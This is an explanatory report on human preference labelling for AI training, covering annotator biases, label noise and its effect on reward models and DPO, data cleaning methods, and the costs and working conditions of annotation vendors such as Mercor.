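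| Friendliness, humour, persuasiveness or other matters of style | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user, or matching the user's writing style | 1.4% |

The researchers concluded that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. But people can only report influences they are aware of, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't mention position. Annotators also knew which reasons fit the guidelines. A confident tone may sway people by making a response seem accurate. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, people marked fewer errors in authoritative answers. An annotator swayed in this way would honestly write that the response was more accurate.

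The choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026) tests written reasons more directly. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to detect 87% of the switches. Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants a response labeled as their selection and asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

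Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. AI raters sorted the written reasons into four kinds:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Described features of the response they had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Described features of the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

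One participant was asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose a response about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

In about a fifth of the swaps, people wrote a plausible defence of a response they had just rejected. These defences were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a sensible explanation records how the annotator decided.

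The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants made them before the swap, with both responses in view. A real project would have recorded those choices correctly. Participants may have missed the swap because they trusted the website or had trouble remembering two short texts. Those who described the response they had actually chosen evidently remembered something about their original choice.

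Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If both sets of labels were equally accurate and their errors independent, each set would be correct on about 67% of pairs. But the pairs were often hard to judge, because they came from an early chatbot and the two responses could be nearly identical in wording.

NVIDIA's annotators were trained, and nearly all of their explanations discussed both responses, whereas Wu's participants saw only one response while writing. So the NVIDIA explanations may well match the annotators' actual reasons more closely. But the low rate of explanations about style mainly shows what annotators thought was worth mentioning, and tone or length may still have affected their choices.

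### Labels without a settled preference

All these biases assume that the annotator had a preference for something to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is sometimes untrue, and that developers should check it before deciding how to combine people's labels. They divide responses from annotators into four categories:

| Category | What happened | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
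| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and use the label cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The task went wrong, for example because the annotator misread it | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The label reflects the annotator's values or taste | Train on it |

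Most of the conflicting ratings from PRISM fell into the first two categories, but four were artifacts. In one of these, a chatbot reply just repeated the user's prompt. The same person rated it 47 out of 100 once and 1 another time, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

Their diagnostics check whether people's preferences stay consistent when a project shows them the same item on another day, rewords it without changing its meaning, reverses the order of the options, or asks about the same value through several different items. A genuine preference should pass all four checks. The researchers also recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to identify people who each interpret a word consistently but differently from one another.

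In PluriHarms, rewording a request sometimes greatly changed its harm rating. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

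Ghafouri and colleagues report that the conflicts persist among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't seem to explain them. They also report that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, which means a project can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

The categories are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. The researchers distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by the content of the item. Unlike a political question, a greeting gives people nothing to have a view about. Their finding that every conflict over generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from that definition.

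Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts, but this figure may also overstate the problem. Removing annotators at random from a small panel will flip some close votes too. A flipped verdict also doesn't show whether the original verdict or the new one was right.

These data are ratings because popular preference datasets rarely show the same person the same item twice. A person's ratings can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone might give two responses 87 and 80 in a generous mood and 54 and 47 in a harsh one, but prefer the first both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that their argument is weakest where one response is clearly better. It applies most strongly to close calls and to questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or too harsh. They suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would cost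 much less than testing every label, but leave open whether filtering out the inconsistent labels would produce a better reward model.

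## How much label error can training absorb?

Training can absorb a good deal of random error in preference labels, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and move the scores in the right direction. It is much less robust to errors that follow a pattern.

### Random flips and patterned errors

Suppose that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that chance then reverses a share e of their labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes

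observed p = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and a probability of 0.74 to a gap of 1.05. The gap has shrunk by half, but A still scores higher. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this holds generally:

observed p − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

As long as chance reverses fewer than half of the labels, the response that people prefer stays ahead. Its lead is smaller, though, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

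| Labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Now suppose that a fifth of the labels go to the longer response regardless of quality, and that B is longer. If careful annotators prefer A 60% of the time, A will win only 48% of the labels (0.8 × 0.6). A might still win by chance with 100 labels, but B will almost certainly win with 10,000, so collecting more data makes the wrong ranking more likely. If a fifth of the labels were instead flipped at random, A would win 56%, and more data would favour A.

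This rule reverses the ranking whenever the shorter response is better but careful annotators prefer it less than 62.5% of the time. Stronger preferences keep their correct order. Tone, flattery and a bias toward one source can have the same effect as length. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's.

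### Wu's label-swapping experiments

Besides testing people, Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* measured what wrong labels do to a reward model. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs that Anthropic published in 2022, swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the result. One was DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2, with 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. The smaller model's results were:

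| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained without swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average margin by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one fell much faster than accuracy. It halved when Wu had flipped about 16% of DeBERTa's training labels and 33% of Gemma's. Accuracy fell less because it depends only on which response scores higher, which random flips mostly preserve.

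Errors in the test labels also make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, the measured change in accuracy is half the real change, so a measured loss of 4.5 points would be a real loss of 9.

The data already contained errors before the swaps. Wu puts the original error rate at 10–15%, while Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite an estimate of 25–30%. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, swapping a random 16% of all labels would bring the total to about 33%.

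The formula is only a rough guide to these results. It implies that swapping 25% of the labels should at least halve every gap, but Gemma's margin did not halve until 33% were swapped. Wu estimated the halving points by fitting a curve and took no measurements between 30% and 50%.

### Errors on close pairs

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap based on each pair's margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the second case, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps, almost as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random.

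This is worrying because annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But Wu reversed the label on every close pair, while annotators who can't tell two responses apart will still be right about half the time.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested a more realistic kind of error. They used a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they knew which labels were wrong. In one condition, they flipped labels at random. In another, they made flips more likely on close pairs, but never above a 50% chance. At the same overall error rate, the two conditions did similar harm. Together, the experiments suggest that guessing on close pairs is no worse than other random error, but that consistently choosing the worse response is very damaging.

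### Choosing the best of 64 responses

A reward model is useful only if it helps to find or produce better responses. To test whether the reward models could find them, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each model scored highest. Wu then graded the selected responses with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. That model's own selections graded 0.335 higher than random picks. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% it was about zero.

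Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, even the one trained on 50% swapped labels, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the results were steadily improving.

With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels contain no information about which response is better, so a gain of zero is unsurprising. The grades measure agreement with a model trained on the original labels, so errors in those labels count as correct. Wu didn't run full reinforcement learning, and both reward models were small compared with those in production, which Wu notes typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more. Gemma tolerated more swaps than DeBERTa, so larger models may tolerate even more, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

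### Results from other models and datasets

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used a larger model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and the newer HelpSteer2 data. The researchers replaced some labels with random ones from the seven-point scale. A random label is as likely to be right as wrong, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly the same as flipping 25%.

| Labels replaced | Roughly equivalent flips | RewardBench score |
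|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.3 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4 |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2 |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2 |

The researchers describe the result at 25% as competitive with clean data, but a drop from 84.3 to 80.4 means about a quarter more errors. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because scores also varied by several points under a much milder kind of noise.

That milder noise moved labels up or down by one step, for example from "better" to "much better". Moving every label this way gave a score of 84.6, slightly above the clean result. A one-step change can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. So misjudging how much better a response is seems to do far less harm than misjudging which response is better, at least with this training method, which learns the boundaries between levels itself.

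Gao and colleagues measured how label error affects a finished language model by using DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue. Below 30% error, each additional ten points of error lowered the model's win rate against the same model before DPO by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of error lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% error but made it worse at 50%.

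Im and Li found that tolerance for label error depends on the task and the model. They used DPO and two similar methods to train models to distinguish statements that expressed a particular attitude from those that didn't. Accuracy held up until the error rate was high if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, but fell sooner if they were close together. A 3-billion-parameter model separated the statements less well than an 8-billion-parameter one and tolerated less error. These judgments are simpler than comparing two long answers, but the results fit Wu's finding that the larger model tolerated more swaps.

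### Correcting the loss for known errors

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, training can compensate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by subtracting part of the loss that each pair would have had with the opposite label. Call the ordinary DPO loss L and the loss with the label reversed L′. The corrected loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L − e × L′] / (1 − 2e)

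Suppose that e is 0.2 and the model gives the better response a 73% chance of winning. With a correct label, the ordinary loss is 0.31, and with a flipped one it is 1.31. The corrected loss is then

- (0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6, or −0.02, if the label is correct
- (0.8 × 1.31 − 0.2 × 0.31) / 0.6, or 1.64, if the label is flipped

Since 80% of labels are correct, the average loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.64, or 0.31, the same as with clean labels. The correction removes the shrinkage in the scores but can't restore the lost information, so robust DPO still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as ordinary DPO with clean labels.

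It also needs the right error rate. Given enough labels, the method estimates the true preference as

estimated p = (observed p − e) / (1 − 2e)

If A wins 74% of the labels and the developer sets e to 20%, the estimate is the correct 90%. Setting e to 10% gives 80%, and setting it to 30% gives 110%, which is impossible. In that last case, training would keep widening the gap between the two scores without reaching its target.

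Developers rarely know the error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four assumed rates on Anthropic's data and got the best results with 10%, well below the 25–30% that Im and Li cite. The best setting may therefore be a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

Robust DPO worked very well when its assumptions held. The researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels, then trained a model to write positive film reviews. Robust DPO earned an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels earned 0.88. The advantage was smaller on Anthropic's data, where nobody had controlled the errors. A 7-billion-parameter model's win rate improved by 51% with robust DPO and 46% with ordinary DPO.

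In a later benchmark, *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained models on four uncleaned datasets. Robust DPO earned a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four, scoring 4.2 against 6.0 on Anthropic's data. The benchmark was designed to compare ways of cleaning data, so its settings may not have suited robust DPO, but the method is not a dependable fix for label error.

One likely reason is that real errors are spread unevenly across a dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so no single error rate fits all the data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each pair from its content, but like the Dawid–Skene method, this approach can treat a shared bias as accuracy.

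### Is a small clean dataset better than a large noisy one?

Removing suspect pairs often helps. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods by training an 8-billion-parameter model on each cleaned dataset. In the best method, six public reward models voted on every pair, and the researchers removed it if more than half disagreed with the label. They also tried flipping those labels instead. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses:

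| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs beat no cleaning on all four datasets, but flipping their labels did so on only one. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label can't fix a pair with a poor prompt. For two methods with an adjustable removal rate, removing about 20–30% generally worked best.

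These results may overstate the benefit, because reward models were used both to clean the data and to grade the outcome. A pair they removed might have recorded a real human preference that reward models don't capture. Better prompts may also explain part of the gain. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking any labels, raised the score on Anthropic's data from 6.00 to 6.72.

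Gao and colleagues also found that filtering helped when errors clustered on close pairs, even when it removed more than half of the pairs, because many of the errors were removed with them. Filtering didn't help against purely random flips, and removing too much data hurt. Their filter used the same scores that defined the right answers, and no real project has those scores.

In the most striking case for small datasets, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA kept only 7,118 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. The best reward model they trained with those pairs scored 94.1 on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others in October 2024. They also cite earlier results on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where 70-billion-parameter models scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2 but no more than 60% when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset.

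Random error alone probably can't explain that difference. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, Anthropic's 160,800 pairs would be worth about 40,000 clean ones if 25% of the labels were wrong. About 40% would have to be wrong for them to be worth only 7,000. The datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the instructions given to annotators. NVIDIA's success is good evidence for careful collection as a whole, but it doesn't show that deleting most of a large dataset would produce the same result.

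A team should remove pairs with unusable prompts or two worthless responses, and correct any bias it can identify. If the remaining errors look random and the error rate is well below 30%, more labels can make up for them. Above 40%, improving label quality helps far more than adding labels, because each label provides so little information.

### What to measure besides accuracy

Before training, trusted annotators should relabel a sample of pairs. The share of labels they overturn gives a rough error rate, but the direction of the errors also matters. If most of the overturned labels favoured the longer response, collecting more labels from the same annotators won't correct that bias.

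After training, several measurements can reveal damage that accuracy hides:

- **Score margins.** The model's predicted probabilities should match how often people actually choose each response. In Wu's experiment, the share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing when half the labels were swapped.
- **The size of mistakes.** A narrow error on a close pair matters less than a large one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a standard Bradley–Terry model preferred the wrong response by 3.8 points on average when it made a mistake, against 0.5 for a model that also learned from preference strength. Different training methods can produce scores on different scales, so a team should compare these errors with the same model's typical margins.
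- **Correlation with length.** In Wu's data, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.22 with only 10% of labels swapped, when accuracy had barely changed.
- **Results by difficulty.** Replacing half the labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* cost two points on safety questions but nine on hard chat questions. An overall average can hide this.

Wu also found that statistical tests could detect even 10% swapped labels, but the tests required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. Most teams have no such reference, but they can swap another 10% of their own labels, retrain, and measure how much worse the model gets. A large drop in performance would suggest that the data already contain nearly as many errors as training can absorb.

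The most direct check of a reward model is to have people compare its highest-scoring response out of 64 with one picked at random. If they don't prefer the highest-scoring response, a rising reward score is not evidence of progress.

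## What does a label cost, and how should a budget be spent?

A single choice between two responses can cost anything from a few dollars to more than a hundred, depending mainly on who makes it and how long it takes. A pair that is ready for training costs more, because several people usually judge it, the vendor adds its own charge, and the team discards some of what it buys:

price per usable pair = labels per pair × hours per label × hourly pay × (1 + mark-up) / (1 − share discarded)

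The mark-up is the vendor's charge as a share of the annotators' pay. Two invented projects show how the parts combine:

| | General chat | Expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per pair | 3 | 3 |
| Hours per label | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hourly pay | $25 | $150 |
| Mark-up | 50% | 50% |
| Share discarded | 30% | 30% |
| Price per usable pair | $16 | $386 |

The expert pair costs 24 times as much because experts are paid six times as much and take four times as long per label. The 30% is about the share of pairs NVIDIA removed from HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA discarded roughly half of all annotations for the earlier HelpSteer2 ratings, and at that rate the two prices would be $22.50 and $540.

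The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as writing guidelines, screening annotators and having staff read the first batches. On a project of a few hundred pairs, these could easily exceed the cost of the labels.

### How long a label takes

The time per label is hard to predict. The professionals in *GDPval* needed over an hour per comparison. Labeling a pair like theirs would cost $964 at $150 an hour, with the other assumptions unchanged.

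The lawyers in JudgmentBench were much faster. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from two large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company, at $125. At the median speeds, this gives the following values per judgment, before any mark-up or discards:

| | At $125 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison (1.92 minutes) | $4.00 | $32.00 |
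| One rubric score (4.73 minutes) | $9.85 | $78.83 |

These rates are estimates of what the time was worth, and many of the lawyers donated their time. The dataset took 242 hours of work, worth about $48,500 at these rates. The law firms supplied about 21 of those hours, which account for 43% of the value.

Medians are a poor basis for a budget, because a few slow judgments add a lot of time. The average judgment took 4.8 minutes, even though Yang and colleagues excluded records longer than half an hour. If every judgment had taken the median time for its format, the average would have been 3.3 minutes. Each lawyer also compared the same three answers in all three combinations, and so had already done much of the reading before the second comparison. Lawyers who see a new pair every time would probably need longer.

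### What annotators earn

Pay varies even more than time. The table below draws on one worker's account in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, job listings from Fortune (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the public job boards of AI training platforms. It also includes a rate for cancer specialists cited in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026).

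| Who does the work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist in the UK who questions chatbots and rates their answers | $15 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Bilingual experts at Mercor | From $10 | Fortune |
| Finance experts at Mercor | Up to $150 | Fortune |
| Experts in law, medicine and finance, by platform | $24 to $300 | AITraining.jobs |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Oncologists | Up to $500 | Unell and colleagues |

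The highest figure appears in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Most of these rates come from advertisements, which show what a platform offers but not how many hours of work it has at that rate. The rates also cover all kinds of AI training work, including writing prompts and rubrics.

In December 2026, AITraining.jobs found that, for the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one. So a high rate doesn't guarantee a better annotator, and a buyer should ask how much of the price reaches the person doing the work.

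Mercor's website claimed an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune. At that rate, a usable pair in the first example, where each label takes six minutes, would cost $55 instead of $16.

### What a $500,000 contract buys

The $500,000 contract that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* would buy about 31,000 usable pairs at $16 a pair, or about 1,300 at $386 a pair. Annotators would need about 13,300 hours to produce the 31,000 pairs, which is equivalent to 56 people working full-time for the six weeks of the contract.

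The real price can be higher. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. A team that trains on only half the pairs it accepts effectively pays double for each pair it uses. Some vendors have also delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Lambert reports that vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers, so a pilot may understate the price of later ones. Standard contracts also often forbid buyers from releasing the data publicly.

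### What Mercor's finances show

We can check the assumed mark-up against Mercor's finances. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) cites documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. Of that, 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

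*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the report in Chinese and adds that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. For every $100 a customer spends, contractors receive about $67 and Mercor keeps about $33, a mark-up of about 50% on what contractors are paid. This is an average across everything Mercor sells, so the mark-up on a particular labelling contract could be quite different.

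Other reports of contractor pay fit these figures. Two-thirds of $614 million works out to about $2.3 million a day. Fortune reported payments of about $2 million a day in January, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put them at more than $4 million a day in August, when Mercor was growing quickly.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 reports that the company expects 56% by 2030. If contractor pay were the only direct cost, a 56% margin would mean a 127% mark-up on that pay, and the $16 pair would cost $24. But Mercor expects some of the margin increase to come from selling different products, so the price of labels may not rise that much.

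The Information compared the first half of 2026 with the whole of 2025 when it reported a 70% increase in revenue. The Chinese summary wrongly describes the increase as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would imply much slower growth.

Annualised revenue also causes confusion, because it projects the current pace over a full year. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor's actual revenue for 2025 was only about $360 million, judging by The Information's figures.

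### Preference labels, rubrics and training environments

None of these figures shows how much companies spend on preference labels, because data vendors now sell many other things too. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed standards for good work. It follows Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours.

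If one such task takes an expert four hours at $150 an hour, it costs $1,286 after the same mark-up and discard rate. That is more than three times the price of the expert pair, though the team can reuse the rubric.

Training environments, another product, are simulated workplaces, often copies of real software, in which an AI agent practises a task and learns from the result. In July 2026 Mercor announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody said the money would speed up investment in evaluation, training and more such environments, and did not mention preference labels.

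Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks, according to 茄子, although Mercor says human experts are still irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. Spending on human expertise can therefore grow rapidly while spending on preference labels stays flat or falls. Arena's revenue is closer to what customers pay for comparisons alone. Lambert puts it at about $100 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of Sacra's estimate for Mercor.

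### Insecure work

High hourly rates don't necessarily mean a good income. If Mercor's 30,000 contractors share $4 million a day and earn $86 an hour on average, each works only about 11 hours a week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, and argues that even the best-paid workers are easily replaced.

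Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday. The job was to rate a chatbot's conversations with users, and a training session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She had just lost one job without warning, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

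These conditions probably affect the labels at least sometimes, because a tired annotator who doesn't know whether there will be work tomorrow has good reason to rush. According to Futurism, Mercor dismissed thousands of data labellers and then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay. It requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said it had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs. None of these reports includes a measure of label quality, so we can't tell from them how much insecure work reduces accuracy.

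Paid training costs much less per hour of work when annotators stay longer. John, the generalist in AlgorithmWatch's account, did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. He therefore effectively earned $11.25 an hour instead of $15, and he had a financial reason to spend as little time as possible on the instructions. Paying him for the training would have raised the company's wage bill for his work by a third, but by only 3% if he had stayed for 360 paid hours.

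### More pairs or more labels per pair?

Suppose that annotators are right 75.5% of the time, which is what 63% agreement implies if they are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. With money for 9,000 labels, a team could label 9,000 pairs once each. It could also collect three labels on each of 3,000 pairs and take the majority choice. If each annotator is right with probability q, then

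P(majority is right) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For q = 0.755, this is 0.430 + 0.419, or about 85%.

To compare the two plans for training, recall that labels with a random error rate e are worth about (1 − 2e)² as many error-free ones. A single label with a 24.5% error rate is worth 0.26 of an error-free label, and a majority label is worth 0.49. The table applies this rule to four ways of spending the same 9,000 labels:

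| Plan | Pairs kept | Correct | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 9,000 | 75.5% | 2,340 |
| Three labels, majority choice | 3,000 | 85% | 1,460 |
| Two labels, and a third only if they differ | 3,800 | 85% | 1,850 |
| Two labels, discarding pairs where they differ | 2,840 | 90% | 1,860 |

For training, single labels are the best choice here. A majority vote of three labels costs as much as three single labels but is worth less than two. Under this rule, it is worth at most 2.25 single labels at any annotator accuracy. Buying single labels also lets the budget cover more pairs and therefore more prompts, a benefit the calculation doesn't count.

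A team that wants majority labels needs to buy a third label only when the first two annotators disagree. If they agree, the third vote can't change the result.

Majority voting works even less well if everyone struggles with the same pairs. Suppose that 51% of pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest. Each annotator is still right 75.5% of the time, but a majority vote of three is no more accurate, because on the hard pairs it is still right only half the time. Voting can't remove a shared preference for long answers either.

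Repeated labels make more sense when pairs are expensive to create. With annotators of this accuracy, three labels per pair are better value once creating a pair costs more than about 1.3 times as much as labelling it. Prompts that chatbot users have already written fall well below that ratio. But if a lawyer spends an hour writing a realistic prompt and 24 minutes judging the responses, creating the pair costs 2.5 times as much as labelling it. Repeating labels is also the only way to use more money when a team has run out of suitable prompts.

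Whichever plan a team chooses, it should keep the individual votes and not just the winner, because the split shows how reliable the label is. If errors are independent, a unanimous label from three people is right 97% of the time, while a two-to-one label is right only 75.5% of the time, no better than a single person's label.

### What greater accuracy is worth

By the same rule, it is worth paying annotators who are right 85% of the time up to 88% more per label than those who are right 75.5% of the time. A 20% pay cut saves nothing if it lowers accuracy from 75.5% to below 73%.

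Experts are worth paying for only on some tasks. In the two invented projects, an expert label costs 24 times as much as one from an ordinary annotator. If experts are right 85% of the time, they are the better buy only when ordinary annotators are right less than about 57% of the time, which is close to guessing. This assumes that errors are random, because more labels can't correct a mistake that annotators share.

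### Test sets need different labels

A test set is for measuring a model, and wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect one:

measured accuracy = 1/2 + (2q − 1) × (true accuracy − 1/2)

Here q is the accuracy of the test labels. A reward model that is right 90% of the time would score 70% on single labels from these annotators and 78% on majority labels. A perfect model would score 75.5% and 85%.

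A team that knows how accurate the labels are can correct the overall score. The 9,000 single labels would then give the model's true accuracy to within about 1.9 percentage points, and the 3,000 majority labels to within 2.1. Majority voting therefore offers no advantage for estimating one overall score. Spreading the labels over as many prompts as possible is also better for finding out which of two systems people prefer overall.

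Repeated labels are valuable when someone will look at individual failures. Developers often read the test pairs that a model got wrong to find out what to fix. For the model that is right 90% of the time, many of those apparent failures would be errors in the labels:

| Test labels | Apparent failures | Share that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 30% | 26% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 39% |
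| Three annotators, unanimous pairs only | 13% | 76% |

With single labels, about three in four apparent failures would be false alarms. With majority labels, more than half still would be. Unanimous labels are much more reliable, but they cover only 45% of the pairs, usually the easier ones. The calculation also assumes that the model and the annotators make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if similar people labelled the model's training data.

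A sensible compromise is to collect one label per pair for most of the training data and several per pair for a smaller test set. An extra label costs the same in either set, but a team can use the test labels to check every later model.

### Choosing the most informative pairs

Money also goes to waste on comparisons with a predictable result. If one response is obviously better, a label for the pair says almost nothing new. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested ways to avoid such pairs. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss tournament used in chess, in which players face opponents with similar scores. It works as follows:

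1. Give every item the same rating, such as 1,000.
2. For each possible pair, use the current ratings to estimate the probability p that the first item will win, and calculate p × (1 − p). An even match scores 0.25, and a match with a 90% favourite scores 0.09.
3. Rank the pairs by this number and have people judge those at the top. In the first round all pairs score the same, so the choice is random.
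4. Raise the rating of each item that did better than expected and lower the rating of each that did worse.
5. Repeat with the new ratings until no informative pairs are left.

The update in step 4 is the one used for chess ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. K limits how far one result can move a rating. If K is 32 and two items start at 1,000, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. In the next round, each is more likely to meet an item with a similar record.

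Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with known values and measured how closely each method's ratings matched them. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs scored with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to produce more accurate ratings, so Swiss InfoGain saved about 86% of the comparisons. At $3.75 per label, the rate with mark-up in the general chat example, that would cut the bill from about $65,600 to $9,400.

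A real project would probably save less. The simulation had no real annotators, and the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model with only 20 small training steps, so a better-fitted model might have needed fewer comparisons. It is also unclear how noisy the simulated choices were, because the paper's formula gives an item rated 100 points higher a 56% chance of winning, but its text gives 64%.

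The method is also meant for ranking a fixed set of items that can all be compared with one another, such as 100 essays, 100 chatbots or 100 responses to one prompt. A preference dataset for training usually has thousands of prompts with two responses each, and it makes little sense to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation. For such data, a team could generate several responses per prompt and use its current reward model to find pairs with similar scores.

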